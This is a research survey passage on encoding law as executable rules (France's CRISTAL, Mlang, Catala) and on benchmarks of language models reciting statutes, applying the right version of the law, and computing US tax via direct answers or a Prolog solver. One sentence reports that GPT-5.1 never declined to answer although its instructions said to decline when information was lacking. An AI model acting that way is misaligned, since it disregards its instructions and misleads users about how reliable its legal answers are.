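That payment system, called CRISTAL, is harder to examine. *Rules, Computation and Politics* describes a study of how it calculates housing benefit. The researchers had no access to CRISTAL's source code, so they wrote their own version of the program and met the ministry officials who write the housing rules. They identified three types of small programming choices that had gone unnoticed. This supports part of Leith's criticism, since a program has to adopt one reading of the law even if nobody consciously chose it. *Experience report* (Merigoux, 2023) covers the programming side of this work and notes that few earlier projects had tried to reproduce a program that a public agency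 already used.

### The program behind French income tax

France's tax authority, the DGFiP, calculates income tax from formal rules. It writes them in M, a language designed for this purpose in 1990, and updates them every year. In *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*, Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko (2020) counted 92,000 lines of M in the 2018 version. Another 35,000 lines in the programming language C, which the DGFiP had not published, controlled how the rules ran.

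Before the researchers could replace the old compiler, they had to find out exactly what programs in M meant, which took more than a year. One difficulty was how M treats a box that a taxpayer leaves blank. Adding 100 to a blank gives 100, as if the blank were zero, but multiplying a blank by 100 gives a blank. At first, the researchers entered test cases by hand into the tax authority's online simulator and compared the results. Later, the DGFiP let them read the old compiler's code in its offices, on condition that they took no information away.

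Their new compiler, Mlang, gave the right results on all 476 usable test cases from the DGFiP. The authority's lawyers write these cases by hand, and the cases cover a limited range of households. The researchers therefore had a program generate about 30,000 more and kept 275 that together exercised much more of the code. These revealed several bugs, all in Mlang. The tests checked whether Mlang reproduced the DGFiP's calculation, so if a rule in M misstated the tax law, both compilers would give the same wrong bill.

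### Ontologies of legal concepts

Some researchers have concentrated on describing legal concepts. In LEGOL, a project that predates the Nationality Act program, developers analysed the entities and relationships in a piece of legislation before writing rules about them. Sergot and colleagues instead started from the question of who is a citizen and defined other concepts only when a rule needed them, so they did not have to decide in advance how to represent everything in the Act.

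The best-known legal ontology is probably the core ontology of the Legal Knowledge Interchange Format (LKIF), which a European research project developed in the late 2000s. It is written in OWL and defines general concepts such as norm, obligation, permission and legal role. Programs can use it to label and connect legal documents, or to infer that an act of one legal kind also belongs to another. It does not contain the rules of any particular statute, so a program cannot calculate how much tax a person owes from the ontology alone.

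OWL also handles exceptions badly, because adding a statement never removes an earlier conclusion. Suppose an ontology states that all patients with diabetes are exempt from charges, and an editor adds that patients who control their diabetes by diet alone are not exempt. A reasoner will derive that a patient who relies on diet alone is both exempt and not exempt, and report a contradiction. The editor can instead limit the first statement to patients who do not rely on diet alone. But under the open-world assumption, the reasoner will then exempt a patient only if the records establish that the patient does not rely on diet alone. Catala would treat the second statement as an exception and apply it only to the patients it describes.

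LKIF's users have mainly been researchers, who have reused its concepts in more specialised ontologies. It has not had a role in law comparable to SNOMED CT's in health care, and none of the French programs described here relies on it.

### Rules as code in 2026

"Rules as code" is the usual name for writing laws and regulations in a form that computers can execute. France has done this for income tax since the 1990s, although the public could not read the code for most of that time. By 2020 the DGFiP, France's tax authority, had approved gradually replacing its old compiler with Mlang, and Merigoux and colleagues expected Mlang to process every French tax return within a few years.

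Catala is at an earlier stage. Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award*, an announcement of a prize presented in May 2026, lists two proofs of concept, one with the DGFiP and one with CNAF, the agency that runs CRISTAL. A proof of concept can show that a design works without any agency using it to pay people. According to OCaml's software directory page *package catala*, Catala's developers still call it a research project with an unstable compiler.

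Agencies that adopt such a language will also have to maintain the rules. In Panthéon-Sorbonne's *Interview with Denis Merigoux and Liane Huttner on the CATALA project*, the team says it has no data to train the program on and updates it whenever the law changes. Researchers have begun to test whether language models can draft the code, which could reduce this work, but someone would still have to check the drafts against the law.

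Formal rules work best for taxes, pensions and benefits, where a statute defines its terms and specifies a calculation. Even there, the program's inputs may require a legal judgement. Under section 121, for example, the tax depends on when a home was the seller's principal residence. If the seller divided each year between two houses, a person has to decide which was the principal residence before the program can calculate the tax.

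Some laws deliberately leave a decision to an official. One clause of the Nationality Act allows a minister to extend a time limit from twelve months to six years in special circumstances. Sergot and colleagues wrote one rule for the normal limit and another for the longer one, which applies only if the user confirms that the minister has approved the extension.

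## Recalling the text and current state of the law

Programmers who formalise a statute work with its text in front of them. A language model that answers a legal question from its weights has to recall the text, and the version it recalls may no longer be in force.

In 2025, leading models could seldom quote Chinese statutes accurately. By late 2026, the best could recite much of the most frequently cited German law. A model also cannot recall amendments made after its training, and it often applies the current rule to events that an older one governs.

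### Reciting Chinese statutes

In *CLAW*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how much Chinese law ten models had memorised. They collected all 306 national statutes in 424 versions and divided them into 64,849 entries. An entry can be an article, a paragraph or a numbered item within a paragraph, because Chinese judgments cite the law in that much detail.

In one task, models had to give the number of a legal provision from its text. Doubao-1.5-Pro did best, naming the right article 58.8% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored about 56%, and Qwen-2.5-Max came fourth with 24.1%. All four are Chinese models and probably saw more Chinese law in training. When the models also had to name the right paragraph, average accuracy fell by about two thirds.

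In the other task, the model received the number and had to recite the text. One of the scores, ROUGE-L, measures how much of each text is covered by the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both, with gaps allowed. A perfect recitation scores 1, and Doubao scored 0.555. GPT-4o rarely reproduced the official wording, but its answers were much closer in meaning. A paraphrase may be good enough for explaining a law to a client, but not for quoting it in court.

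Xu and colleagues also examined the mistakes of DeepSeek-R1. The table gives one example of each main kind.

| Error | Provision requested | What the model produced |
|---|---|---|
| Merged provisions | Advertising Law, article 45: managers of public places must stop advertising they know to be illegal | The right text, followed by a fine from article 64 |
| Wrong number | Administrative Litigation Law, article 25(3): the successor of a dissolved organisation may sue | Article 25(4), on lawsuits by prosecutors |
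| Superseded wording | Civil Procedure Law of 2017, article 43(3): judges who take bribes are liable | A passage from a much older version, on asking for a decision to be reconsidered |
| Invented text | Exit and Entry Administration Law, article 48: foreigners with permanent residence may live and work in China | A rule about people stranded by disasters or equipment failure |

Some of these errors would do little harm. The fine for illegal advertising exists, so a lawyer who relied on the first answer would mainly have the wrong citation. Small errors can matter more. In another answer, DeepSeek-R1 named the court as the recipient of seized property, which by law goes to the state treasury.

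### How recitation affects legal reasoning

A model that recalls the wrong provision can reason validly from it and still reach the wrong result. Xu and colleagues tested whether better recall went with better reasoning by giving the same ten models 254 cases that China's Supreme People's Court had published as guidance. Each prompt contained the facts, the court's decision and a question about the main dispute, but no statutes. Another language model scored the answers out of 100.

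Models that were better at identifying paragraphs tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.70). This is weak evidence because the researchers tested only ten models and did not check whether individual recitation errors carried over into the case answers. Doubao, the best at reciting, came seventh in reasoning. Reciting a provision that the question names is easier than working out from the facts which provision applies. The prompts also revealed the court's decision, so the models only had to justify a known result.

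A newer German study tested more models and found a stronger correlation. Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBam*, asked 32 models to recite 200 provisions and to write full legal opinions on 81 practice exam cases. Half of the provisions were the ones cited most in the exam's reference answers, and half were the ones cited most by German courts. Claude Opus 5 had ROUGE-L scores of 74.5 and 90.0 out of 100 on the two sets. On the exam set, half of the models scored about 20 or less. As with medical codes, models probably remember common provisions best, so these scores are weak evidence of how well they remember obscure statutes.

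Recitation had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the quality of the opinions, and 0.75 after the researchers adjusted for general ability. Yet supplying the provisions cited in the reference answers raised the scores of seven models by only 2 to 6 points out of 100. The best of the seven had scored 44 without them, compared with 76 for Claude Opus 5. Missing statutory text therefore explains only a small part of the gap. A model that has memorised the statutes has probably also learned more from court decisions and commentaries, which the researchers did not supply in this test.

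### When the law changes

Suppose a German landlord gives a tenant notice, and the tenant objects by email on 20 February 2025. Whether the objection is valid depends on which version of section 574b of the German Civil Code applies.

| Version | In force | Form of the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Until 31 December 2024 | In writing, with a handwritten signature |
| New | From 1 January 2025 | Any readable text that names the sender, such as an email |

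The example comes from *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026). A legal database can store both versions with their dates. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026), for instance, uses a collection of Chinese statutes in which every provision has a start date and an end date. When a legislature amends a provision, an editor closes the old entry and adds a new one.

Training does not update a model's weights in this way. If older texts state that a tenant must sign a letter and newer ones state that an email is enough, the model may learn both rules without reliably linking them to their dates.

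*LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models which version of a Chinese statute was in force on a given date. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 60.6%. In about 85% of the errors, the model named the right statute but the wrong version. Letting GPT-5.4 reason for longer did not help. The model left out the version less often but invented one more often.

Training a model to recite statutes may help a little. *LegalOne* (2026) did this, and its version with 8 billion weights scored 47% on this test, compared with 40% for a general model of similar size.

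### Choosing between the old rule and the new one

Courts often apply repealed law, because the rule in force when the relevant events happened usually governs the dispute. A Chinese court deciding in 2023 whether a 2016 guarantee is valid may have to use a statute that the Civil Code replaced in 2021.

*CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) tests whether models can handle such cases in Korean law. Each of its 100 questions on timing summarises a real judgment and describes a later change in the law. Two key dates, such as the day a new statute was published and the day it took effect, divide time into three periods. Each of the four possible answers places the defendant's act and the trial in a different combination of periods, and the model has to choose the one that would lead to the same result as the real case. A law professor reviewed the task and the answer options.

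| Model and reasoning effort | Old rule governs | New rule governs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 5.3% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5, low | 42.7% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5, high | 49.3% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | 20.0% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low | 72.0% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 62.0% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% |

When the old rule governed, Llama and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning effort did far worse than chance because they systematically chose dates to which the new rule would apply. More reasoning helped both GPT-5 and Gemini, but GPT-5 still got half of the old-rule questions wrong at its highest setting.

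Each of these 100 questions describes the change in the law, so they do not test memory. Only eight concern amended statutes. The other 92 involve laws that the Constitutional Court struck down or precedents that the courts changed, so the scores may not reflect how well models handle ordinary amendments.

Models show a similar bias toward new law in a much larger collection of cases about replaced statutes. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, gathered 51,956 Chinese judgments from 2022 to 2024. They gave nine models samples of these cases without the court's reasoning and asked which provisions applied. A provision counted as correct only if the model also chose the right version. Every model scored above 70% when the Civil Code governed and below 25% when an older statute did.

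The models' weights nevertheless contain more information about the two versions of the law than the models use without a reminder. In a separate quiz, the models correctly identified whether a provision came from the Civil Code or an older statute 88% to 100% of the time. They also correctly answered more than 80% of questions about which law applies to past events. Adding a hint about timing to the prompt raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the old-law cases from about 13% to 50%, although Claude Opus 4.6 stayed below 20%.

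### Invented citations

Models also cite laws and court decisions that do not exist, and lawyers in several countries have submitted such citations to courts without checking them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier evidence, including a 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues. In that study, general-purpose models such as GPT-4 gave false answers to more than half of legal queries and were poor at recognising their own errors.

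Newer models still have this problem when they work from memory. Manrique and colleagues tested 15 of them, without internet access, on 1,042 questions about Colombian law that legal experts had checked. The best model got 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions right, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness when it had to write its own answer. Only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct, and the rest were either the wrong provision or did not exist. Readers could easily miss these errors, because the models whose answers seemed most relevant tended to be less accurate.

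Commercial legal research tools search a collection of real documents before they answer. Magesh and colleagues (2025) found that such tools, including Lexis+ AI and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, still gave wrong answers 17% to 33% of the time, although vendors had advertised them as "hallucination-free". The model can still misread the documents it finds or rely on one that does not apply.

### Looking the law up

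One reply to these results is that nobody should expect a model to recite the law, because an AI agent with a search tool can look up statutes as lawyers do. Prior and colleagues tested this with expert-checked German questions. Some concerned amendments made after the models were trained, and others concerned past events governed by an older version of the law. The table shows how often the models reached the right legal conclusion on questions about a single provision.

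| Model | Law that applies | From memory | Web search | Search limited by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Amended after training | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Amended after training | 24% | 63% | 83–87% |
| GPT-5.2 | Older version | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older version | 35% | 64% | 79–81% |

GPT-5.1's score of 40% from memory does not show that it could recall the new law, because many questions had only two possible conclusions and none of its answers had fully correct reasoning. It never declined to answer, although its instructions were to decline if it lacked information.

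In the last column, a program took the date from the question and removed every version of the law not in force on that date. The model received the most relevant remaining provisions. This worked much better than an ordinary web search, which did worse on questions about older law. But even with the right versions available, these models' reasoning was fully correct only about half the time. The method also works only if the question states the decisive date. In a dispute that lasts several years, somebody first has to decide which event determines that date.

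Xu and colleagues describe how a web search can fail. They asked DeepSeek-R1 for article 82 of China's Securities Law as it stood in August 2014, when it banned the use of public funds to trade securities. The model found a page from 1998 on which article 82 was about company takeovers, a rule that a 2005 revision had moved to article 89. It identified the page's date but used the text anyway, because two other pages seemed to confirm it.

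An agent must also detect when it has not found enough law to answer a question. Another part of CALRK-Bench gave the model only some of the provisions it needed, and the model had to choose the missing one or state that nothing was missing. GPT-5 was right 72% of the time with minimal reasoning and 65% with slightly more. Jung and colleagues suggest that the model filled the gap from memory instead of identifying the missing provision.

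The reply is good, but it implies that the weights alone are not a reliable source for the wording of the law or for which version applies, so someone has to maintain a dated record of the statutes. Germany has no official, machine-readable database of past versions, so Prior and colleagues used a privately run website. Language models cannot yet maintain such a record unsupervised. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a test in which models had to work amendments into the text of a statute. They produced exactly the right text for 50% of single amendments and 21% of series of amendments.

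This concession is limited, because a collection of dated texts is much simpler than a formal version of the law such as a Catala program, and nobody has to translate its rules into logic. A model's memory can also help it search. In one method from the German exam study, a model named relevant provisions from memory and a program then fetched their text. This found 9.0% of the provisions in the reference answers, compared with 3.5% for a search by wording and meaning. Both figures are low partly because the search could return only ten passages per case, while the reference answers cited 52 provisions on average.

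## Applying tax law: direct answers compared with a solver

A model that has the right version of a statute in its prompt still has to apply it to the facts. Researchers have studied this step closely in US tax law, where a calculation has one right answer. They compare a model that works out the answer itself with one that only translates the case into formal facts for a symbolic solver.

The solver design usually calculated tax more accurately than models answering directly when it used rules that people had already formalised. Models did better on their own when a question needed no arithmetic. Neither result shows what models remember about tax law, because the researchers supplied the statutes in every condition, either as text or as formal rules.

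### The SARA cases

Most of this research uses SARA (StAtutory Reasoning Assessment), which was introduced in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2020). SARA includes nine sections of the US tax code, edited to remove very specialised rules and references to other sections. They cover tax rates, marital status, dependents, deductions, exemptions and a tax on employers.

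The researchers then wrote 376 short cases. In 276 of them, the question is whether a statement is true, for example that a certain subsection applies to Alice. These cases come in pairs, one where the subsection applies and one where it doesn't. In the other 100, the question is how much tax someone owes. The researchers made these 100 by combining shorter cases and removing any contradictions by hand.

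Holzenberger and colleagues also translated the nine sections and all 376 cases into Prolog, much as Sergot and colleagues had done with most of the British Nationality Act. With these translations, a solver answers every case correctly, which shows that formal rules can capture this part of the law. But people did all the translating, and they warn that writing such a program takes experts and that a small mistake can ruin the result.

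### One case worked both ways

One of the 100 tax cases concerns a married couple, Alice and Bob, who have a son, Charlie. Bob lived separately from 2017 to 2019. Alice paid 40% of the upkeep of the home where she and Charlie lived, and Bob paid the rest. In 2018 Alice earned $36,991 and Bob earned $41,990. They filed a joint return and took the standard deduction, a fixed amount that taxpayers can subtract from their income. The question is how much tax they owe for 2018.

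A model that answers directly has to find the relevant rules in about 16 pages of text and work through these steps:

1. The law treats some people who live apart from their spouse as unmarried, but only if they file a separate return and pay more than half the upkeep of the home. Alice does neither, so the couple count as married.
2. Their joint income is $36,991 + $41,990 = $78,981.
3. The standard deduction for a couple in 2018 is $24,000, which leaves $54,981 of taxable income.
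4. At this income, a couple owes $5,535 plus 28% of everything above $36,900. That is $5,535 + 0.28 × $18,081 = $10,597.68, or $10,598 to the nearest dollar.

In the solver design, the model writes only the facts. The marriage, Alice's income and the joint return look like this:

```
marriage_(m).
agent_(m, alice).
agent_(m, bob).
start_(m, "2012-04-05").

income_(i).
agent_(i, alice).
amount_(i, 36991).
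start_(i, "2018-12-31").

joint_return_(r).
agent_(r, alice).
agent_(r, bob).
start_(r, "2018-01-01").
end_(r, "2018-12-31").
```

Each group of lines names an event and records who took part, when it happened and, for the income, the amount of money. The model writes nothing about the standard deduction, because the rules calculate it. The model then submits the query `tax(alice, 2018, Amount)`, and the solver finds the rules it needs and fills in the amount.

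The two designs fail in different ways. *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) examined the 22 tax cases in which GPT-4's direct answer was off by at least 10%. None of the errors was in the arithmetic. In ten cases, GPT-4 denied people a personal exemption for years between 2010 and 2017, although the statute removed the exemption only from 2018. A solver with correct rules would not make this mistake, but it also needs correct facts. In SARA's notation, the "agent" of a `son_` event is the child and the "patient" is the parent. If a model swapped them when recording that Charlie is Alice's son, the solver would treat Alice as Charlie's son and continue the calculation.

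The answer of $10,598 is right only under SARA's edited law, from which Holzenberger and colleagues cut the subsection that lowered tax rates for 2018 to 2025. OpenAI used this case word for word to demonstrate GPT-4 in March 2023, and presented the model's answer of $10,597.68 as the couple's real tax bill. When Blair-Stanek and colleagues restored the subsection, GPT-4 gave the correct figure under the actual law, $6,216.72. A model can only apply the rules it is given, and a Prolog translation of the edited sections would have produced the same wrong bill.

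### Results on 100 tax bills

Models have improved quickly on these cases. *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023) left out the 100 tax bills because GPT-3 was so poor at calculating with large numbers. GPT-4 came within a dollar of the right amount on 31 of them.

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026) compared three methods on the same 100 cases. In the first, the model received the statutes and the case as text and calculated the tax directly. In the second, it received the same text but wrote a Prolog program containing both the rules and the facts. In the third, the solver used SARA's hand-coded rules, and the model translated only the facts, with five similar cases and their translations as examples. An answer had to be right to the nearest dollar. If a program failed to run or took more than ten seconds,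 the system abstained.

| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Direct answer | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| GPT-5 | Model writes rules and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 |
| GPT-5 | Hand-coded rules and examples | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| GPT-4.1 | Direct answer | 48 | 52 | 0 | $532.84 |
| GPT-4.1 | Model writes rules and facts | 39 | 31 | 30 | $228.89 |
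| GPT-4.1 | Hand-coded rules and examples | 87 | 8 | 5 | $247.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Direct answer | 74 | 26 | 0 | $304.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Model writes rules and facts | 38 | 10 | 52 | $249.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Hand-coded rules and examples | 40 | 16 | 44 | $378.73 |

GPT-4.1 with hand-coded rules got more cases right than the newer GPT-5 did by answering directly. But DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained to write out long chains of thought before answering, did much better without the solver. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that such training helps with calculation but interferes with the simpler task of imitating example translations. Ordinary chat models were generally better at that task in their tests.

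The comparison also favours the solver because the model that translated facts was given five solved cases, while the model that answered directly was given none. Holzenberger and colleagues built the 100 cases by recombining shorter ones, so some of the examples may have shared whole sentences with the case being tested. The gain therefore comes from the hand-coded rules and the examples together, and the study doesn't separate their effects.

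Even with this help, 14 of GPT-5's 100 cases ended in a wrong answer or an abstention. The hand-coded rules give the right result whenever the facts are right, so these failures must come from the translation. Longer cases failed more often with every method, and most real tax returns contain far more information than a SARA case.

### What an error costs

A $10,000 tax error does more harm than a $1 error, so Jurayj and colleagues estimated what each system's errors would cost and averaged the result over the 100 cases.

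| What the system does | Cost |
|---|---|
| Overstates the tax | The whole overstatement |
| Understates it by more than $5,000 and more than 10% of the tax owed | 20% of the shortfall |
| Abstains | $270 |
| Gives the right amount or a smaller understatement | $0 |

The 20% is the US penalty for a substantial understatement of tax. The $270 is what the average American spends on filing taxes, according to the Internal Revenue Service, and represents the price of getting the answer elsewhere.

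Suppose the correct amount is the $10,598 from the example. An answer of $12,598 would cost the couple $2,000 in overpaid tax. An answer of $8,598 would cost nothing, because the $2,000 shortfall is too small for the penalty. An answer of $4,598 would leave a $6,000 shortfall and cost $1,200 in penalties.

Jurayj and colleagues call the average the break-even price, because a company that paid for its system's errors and abstentions would have to charge at least this much. GPT-5 with hand-coded rules had the lowest break-even price, at $15.78. In their discussion, the researchers attribute this figure to a system that requires two runs to agree, but their results table lists it for a single run and lists $29.28 for two agreeing runs.

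Five abstentions at $270 each account for $13.50 of the $15.78 average. GPT-5's nine wrong answers therefore cost only about $228 in total, so they must have been small overstatements or understatements that the formula penalises lightly or not at all. GPT-4.1's eight errors with the same method cost about $23,400. A few large mistakes can make up most of the average, and the researchers' margin of error for GPT-4.1's $247.99 is plus or minus $342.

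As Jurayj and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison between $15.78 and $270 also leaves out the cost of translating the statutes and example cases by hand. That cost would be small per person if millions of people used the system. A more serious problem is that the $270 is an average over real tax returns, while the $15.78 comes from short cases under nine simplified sections. The result shows that a solver can greatly reduce the cost of a system's errors, but it can't be used to predict the price of a real service.

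### Abstaining when two answers disagree

A system can also abstain when two attempts at the same case produce different amounts. Jurayj and colleagues tried this with two runs of the same method and with single runs of two different methods.

| Model | Answers that had to agree | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Two direct answers | 42 | 13 | 45 |
| GPT-4.1 | Two solver answers | 81 | 5 | 14 |
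| GPT-4.1 | One direct, one solver | 47 | 0 | 53 |
| GPT-5 | Two direct answers | 73 | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-5 | Two solver answers | 84 | 6 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | One direct, one solver | 71 | 5 | 24 |

All the solver answers in this table used hand-coded rules. When GPT-4.1 gave an answer only if its direct and solver answers matched, none of its 47 answers was wrong. Two different methods are less likely to produce the same wrong answer, since a misread statute and a mistranslated fact will seldom lead to the same dollar amount.

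Even with no errors in 47 answers, the true error rate could be as high as about 6%. GPT-5 gave five wrong answers under the same rule, so the two methods can agree on a wrong amount. GPT-4.1's 53 abstentions cost $143.10 per case, while using two solver answers cost $40.08 but left five errors. A tax office that worries most about undetected mistakes might accept the higher cost, but a taxpayer with simple finances probably would not.

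Agreement between runs is also a poor check on the facts of a case. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, added contradictions to SARA cases, such as stating that Alice and Bob file both jointly and separately. The four models that were most accurate on the unaltered cases ignored most of the contradictions, giving the original case's answer 63% to 76% of the time. Across three runs of each model, the answers differed for only 11% to 35% of the contradictory cases.

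When the researchers asked the same models in a separate prompt whether the facts were consistent, the models caught 75% to 83% of the contradictions. They caught nearly all conflicts about filing status but fewer than 60% of those about dependents. Some of the conflicts about dependents were debatable because a child doesn't always count as a dependent.

Sadowski and Chudziak compared repeated direct answers but did not pair a direct answer with a solver. Most of the answers were generated with little or no randomness, which makes disagreement less likely. A solver would not necessarily do better, because Prolog reports a contradiction in the facts only if someone has written a rule to detect it.

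### Had the models seen the test?

High scores on SARA might also reflect contamination, meaning that a model's training data included test questions or answers. Anyone has been able to download SARA since 2020, and each case's file contains both the question and the answer. OpenAI used a SARA case in its demonstration, so at least one developer had the file, but this doesn't show that GPT-4 was trained on it.

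*Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) checks for contamination using the multiple-choice quiz from *Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023). Each question offers the exact text of a test case, three versions with a few words replaced by synonyms, and "none of the above". All four texts have the same meaning, so a model that reliably picks the original has probably seen it before.

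Models also favour certain positions, such as option A, whatever the text. The researchers therefore begin with a quiz in which all four texts are reworded and note which positions the model rarely chooses. They then put the original text in those positions and correct the score for guessing:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is how often the model chooses a given position when it contains the original, and p<sub>e</sub> is how often it chooses that position when it contains a reworded text. If a model chooses option B 70% of the time when B is the original and 10% of the time when B is a reworded text, κ is 0.60 / 0.90, or about 67%.

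Kordjamshidi and colleagues' highest estimates of contamination ranged from 29% for GPT-4o to 92% for Gemini 3 Pro. Models with high estimates also tended to do well on SARA's true-or-false questions. However, newer models are usually more capable and have seen more recent web text, so estimates and scores would rise together even if contamination did not affect the scores.

A model may also choose the original because it sounds more natural. The synonyms included "no additional taxpayer" for "no other taxpayer", and a careful reader could sometimes guess which version a person had written. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) cites an argument that memorised text cannot be distinguished from predictable text in short passages, and SARA cases average only 46 words. Giving models the same quiz on newly written cases would show how often they guess correctly without having seen the text.

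A model that has memorised test items may not score higher on them. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes earlier work by Magar and Schwartz in which models had memorised test items without using them to answer. The quiz is therefore good evidence that many models recognise SARA's wording, but weak evidence about how much this helps them answer its questions.

### Changing the cases and the rules

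A more direct test changes the questions so that memorised answers no longer work. Kordjamshidi and colleagues built SARA+, a set of variations on the original cases, to do this. In some variations a language model changed the amounts in a case by up to 30%, and in others it changed numbers and dates in the statutes. The researchers made every change in both the English text and the Prolog version, then ran the Prolog to get the new answers.

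The table shows direct answers to true-or-false questions that require calculation, such as whether Alice owes a stated amount. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Model | Highest contamination estimate | Original | Case changed | Rules changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92% | 99% | 86% | 84% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | Not measured | 98% | 85% | 85% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61% | 98% | 84% | 85% | 82% |
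| GPT-5.1 | 57% | 97% | 85% | 84% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 95% | 83% | 84% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37% | 80% | 82% | 81% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 29% | 80% | 80% | 81% | 80% |

GPT-5's direct score fell from 98% to 73% when both the case and the rules changed. When GPT-5 only translated the facts and a solver applied the hand-coded rules, it scored 95% on all four versions. Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that contamination had inflated the direct scores and that the solver design handles new situations better. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had the lowest contamination estimates, and their direct scores did not fall.

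However, when both the case and the rules changed, GPT-4.1's score with the solver fell from 94% to 84% and GPT-4o's from 92% to 80%, no better than their scores when answering directly.

One column of Kordjamshidi and colleagues' summary of the earlier tax study is misleading. It lists GPT-5 with hand-coded rules at 50 right and 2 wrong, but in the original study those figures belong to a combined method, which required the answer from GPT-5 with hand-coded rules to match one from a program whose rules GPT-5 had written itself. Without this requirement, GPT-5 with hand-coded rules got 86 right and 9 wrong.

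### Other explanations for the drop

Besides contamination, the lower scores may reflect how close the false statements were to the truth. In the questions with changed cases, they were off by only 1% to 5%. If the right tax is $10,598, a false statement would be off by between about $106 and $530. A model that estimates the tax roughly may reject an amount that is far off but accept one this close. A solver calculates the exact amount, so a small error is no harder for it to detect than a large one.

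When only the rules changed, the researchers kept the original statements and recalculated which were true. A small change in a tax rate could also make a true statement slightly wrong.

The pattern across models is also hard to explain by contamination. When only one thing changed, the five strongest models in the table all scored between 83% and 86%. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell about as much as GPT-5.1's, although their contamination estimates were 92% and 57%. If memorised answers had produced the original scores, the most contaminated models should have lost the most. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o may not have dropped because they were already below 85%.

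A shared limit near 85% could mean that about 15% of the changed questions are unusually hard, or that their reference answers are wrong. Those answers came from the same Prolog rules that the solver runs. If the English and Prolog versions of a changed statute differed, a model that applied the English text correctly would be marked wrong, while the solver version would be marked right. Kordjamshidi and colleagues checked all the new rules by hand but only some of the new cases. A tax expert could determine which explanation is correct by reviewing the questions that every strong model got wrong.

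Questions that ask for the amount of tax avoid the problem of near misses. On these questions, GPT-5's direct score fell only from 80% to 74% when both the case and the rules changed, and its solver score rose from 83% to 89%. Across all twelve models, the average direct score fell from 58% to 50% and the average solver score fell from 83% to 80%. With about 100 cases per set, a change of a few points for one model may be due to chance.

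The solver still calculates tax better on the changed cases, but the fall from 98% to 73% probably overstates how much GPT-5 had relied on memory. Some of the drop may also come from memorised law, because a model that learned the real tax rates in training may apply them even when the prompt contains different ones. The researchers did tell the models to follow the supplied text. This mistake would matter to a tax office because legislatures often change rates.

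### Questions without arithmetic

The solver lost its advantage on questions that need no calculation, such as whether someone counts as a dependent. GPT-5 got 90% of them right by answering directly and 81% with the solver, and direct answers were better for all twelve models. When the researchers reworded the cases without changing their meaning, GPT-5 scored 90% directly and 82% with the solver.

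Since SARA's own translations always lead to the right answer, the solver's errors on the original questions must again come from the models' translations. These questions often depend on family relationships, living arrangements and employment, which the model must record in a fixed notation. The researchers' instructions had to explain, for instance, that the "agent" of a payment is the person who pays but the "agent" of a service is the employee. If the model leaves out a fact or records it in the wrong form, the solver may conclude that a rule doesn't apply. A model that answers directly from the text doesn't have to use this notation.

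Scores were stable on reworded cases, which is also evidence against the models having merely memorised the wording. GPT-5.2's direct score rose from 86% to 92%. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models often answer a reworded question correctly after failing the original, and warns that this sensitivity can be mistaken for contamination.

Direct scores also depend on how much the model may write before it answers. Kordjamshidi and colleagues let GPT-5.2 reason first, and it calculated the exact tax in 73% of cases. Sadowski and Chudziak ran GPT-5.2 on its default settings and accepted only a number, and it came within 10% of the right amount in just 30% of cases. A fair comparison between direct answers and a solver therefore requires letting the model work through the problem first.

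### When the model writes the rules too

Kordjamshidi and colleagues' solver always used rules that people had written. In Jurayj and colleagues' study, GPT-5 got 53 cases right when it had to write the rules itself and 76 when it answered directly. OpenAI's o3 did better when it wrote the rules, with 75 right instead of 56. Both models had to write a new program for every case, so they could misstate the law each time.

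A system can instead have the model write the rules once, test them and reuse them. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) does this with US tax forms and their official instructions. The model writes a small function for each computed box on a form. A program then runs the functions on sample tax returns and compares every box with the correct value. The model rewrites any function that gives a wrong result.

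The researchers tested the finished programs on returns from *TaxCalcBench* (2025). The best models of mid-2025 had calculated fewer than a third of the returns in this benchmark correctly. The table shows the share of returns for 2025 that newer models got entirely right.

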